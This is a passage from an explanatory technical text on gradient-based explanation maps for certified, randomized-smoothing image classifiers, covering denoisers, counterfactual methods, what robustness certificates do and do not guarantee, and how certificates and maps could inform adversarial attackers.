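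Other counterfactual methods also use networks besides the classifier being explained. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) explains arbitrary ImageNet classifiers with a diffusion model and an adversarially robust classifier. The robust classifier keeps the process from settling on meaningless changes. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) describes such an auxiliary classifier as a confounding element and replaces it with a filter based on the diffusion model's implicit classifier. This filter still brings in knowledge from outside the classifier being explained.

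An explanation also depends on the image at which the gradient is taken. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) got better explanations from classifier gradients taken at noise-free images than from gradients taken directly at noisy ones. This makes sense for a classifier that never trained on noise. A denoiser can therefore change an explanation map by giving the classifier a more familiar image, even before it filters the gradient.

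### When a standard and a certified model give different maps

If a standard model and a certified one give different maps for the same photograph, the difference may come from the display, the class score or sampling error. Once the reader has ruled those out, the maps show that the two models respond differently to small changes in that photograph. They don't show which model uses better evidence, or that the standard model's map is wrong.

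To find the cause in a system with a denoiser, we can add one component at a time:

- the classifier's gradient at the original photograph;
- its gradient at a denoised noisy copy;
- the same gradient after it passes back through the denoiser;
- the average over many noisy copies.

A change at the second step comes from the image. Denoised images differ from ordinary photographs, so Hedayatnia and colleagues trained their classifier further on them. A change at the third step comes from the denoiser's filtering, and a change at the fourth comes from averaging. If the certified system also has a retrained classifier, the comparison needs another step for the new weights.

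A certified model's map may not show what a standard model relies on, even though the map is clearer and the two models often predict the same label. Suppose a hospital uses a standard network for its higher accuracy but shows doctors maps from a certified version. The standard network detects disease partly from fine grain that one scanner leaves in its images. Smoothing hides the grain, so the certified version's map highlights only the lungs. The doctors see no sign of this, and the standard network fails when the hospital replaces the scanner.

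The earlier two-feature example shows the same problem. The certified map can still suggest something to test. If it highlights the lungs, an engineer can blur them and check whether the standard network's accuracy falls more than it does after blurring a random area of the same size. The result would be evidence about the standard network because the test runs on that network. It wouldn't rule out that the network also uses the scanner's grain, which needs a separate test.

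Similar maps don't prove that two classifiers use the same evidence either. Passing their gradients through the same denoiser could remove the details that differ.

### What the certificate assures

Readers may trust an explanation map too much because the model is certified. The certificate covers only the predicted label, and the map needs its own certificate, usually with a smaller radius. The guarantee for the label is also narrower than readers might assume from the word "certified".

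Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. A certificate doesn't show that the label is correct or that nobody has tampered with the image. If an attacker has already altered a gazelle photograph so that it lies well inside the region the model labels "dog", it can get a certificate for "dog".

A certificate implies little about an explanation map. For example, a classifier that gives the same class an expected score of 0.75 for every image has poor accuracy, but at σ = 0.5 it certifies every image to a radius of 0.34. This classifier ignores the image, so the true gradient of its score is zero everywhere. A map estimated from its random votes would contain only sampling error, and rescaling would make it as bright as any other.

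Real classifiers certify many wrong labels as well. In an ImageNet test by Zargarbashi and colleagues, ordinary smoothing certified 70.06% of images at a radius of 0.14, but only 56.08% of images were both certified and correctly labelled, so about one certified label in five was wrong. A gradient map can still explain such a label faithfully, and it may look convincing.

Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help an attacker by showing where searching is pointless, so they recommend giving them only to trusted users. They add that the usual certificates cover small changes in pixel values but not rotations, hidden behaviour planted during training, or theft of the model. A company that takes "certified" to mean "secure" might neglect its other defences.

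There seems to be no direct published reply to the argument, but Zargarbashi and colleagues describe a use of certificates that answers part of it. They certify the image that the system receives, whether or not someone has altered it. If an attacker moved the original image by at most r, the original lies within r of the received image, so a certificate of radius r on the received image guarantees that the attack did not change the label. The certificate can't show whether an attack took place.

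Cullen and colleagues accept that the label stays constant if the attacker's changes are within the certified radius. They dispute how useful this is when nobody knows how large a change an attacker will make. In the gazelle example, the certificate protects well against a change of length 0.5 but gives no protection against one of length 3, which can still be hard to see when spread over a whole photograph. It also doesn't help if the model already mislabels the original image.

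Cohen and colleagues point out that, even inside the certified radius, an attacker can reduce the winning vote share to just over one half without changing the true majority. A prediction based on a limited number of noisy copies will then often abstain. For a system that has to act on every image, frequent abstentions could be as damaging as wrong labels.

Publishing the map with the certificate may make attacks even easier. The radius gives the minimum distance an attacker has to move the image, and an accurate gradient map shows the direction in which the winning score falls fastest. The gradient that explains the prediction to users also helps attackers, so Cullen and colleagues' advice to limit access to certificates applies to accurate maps as well.
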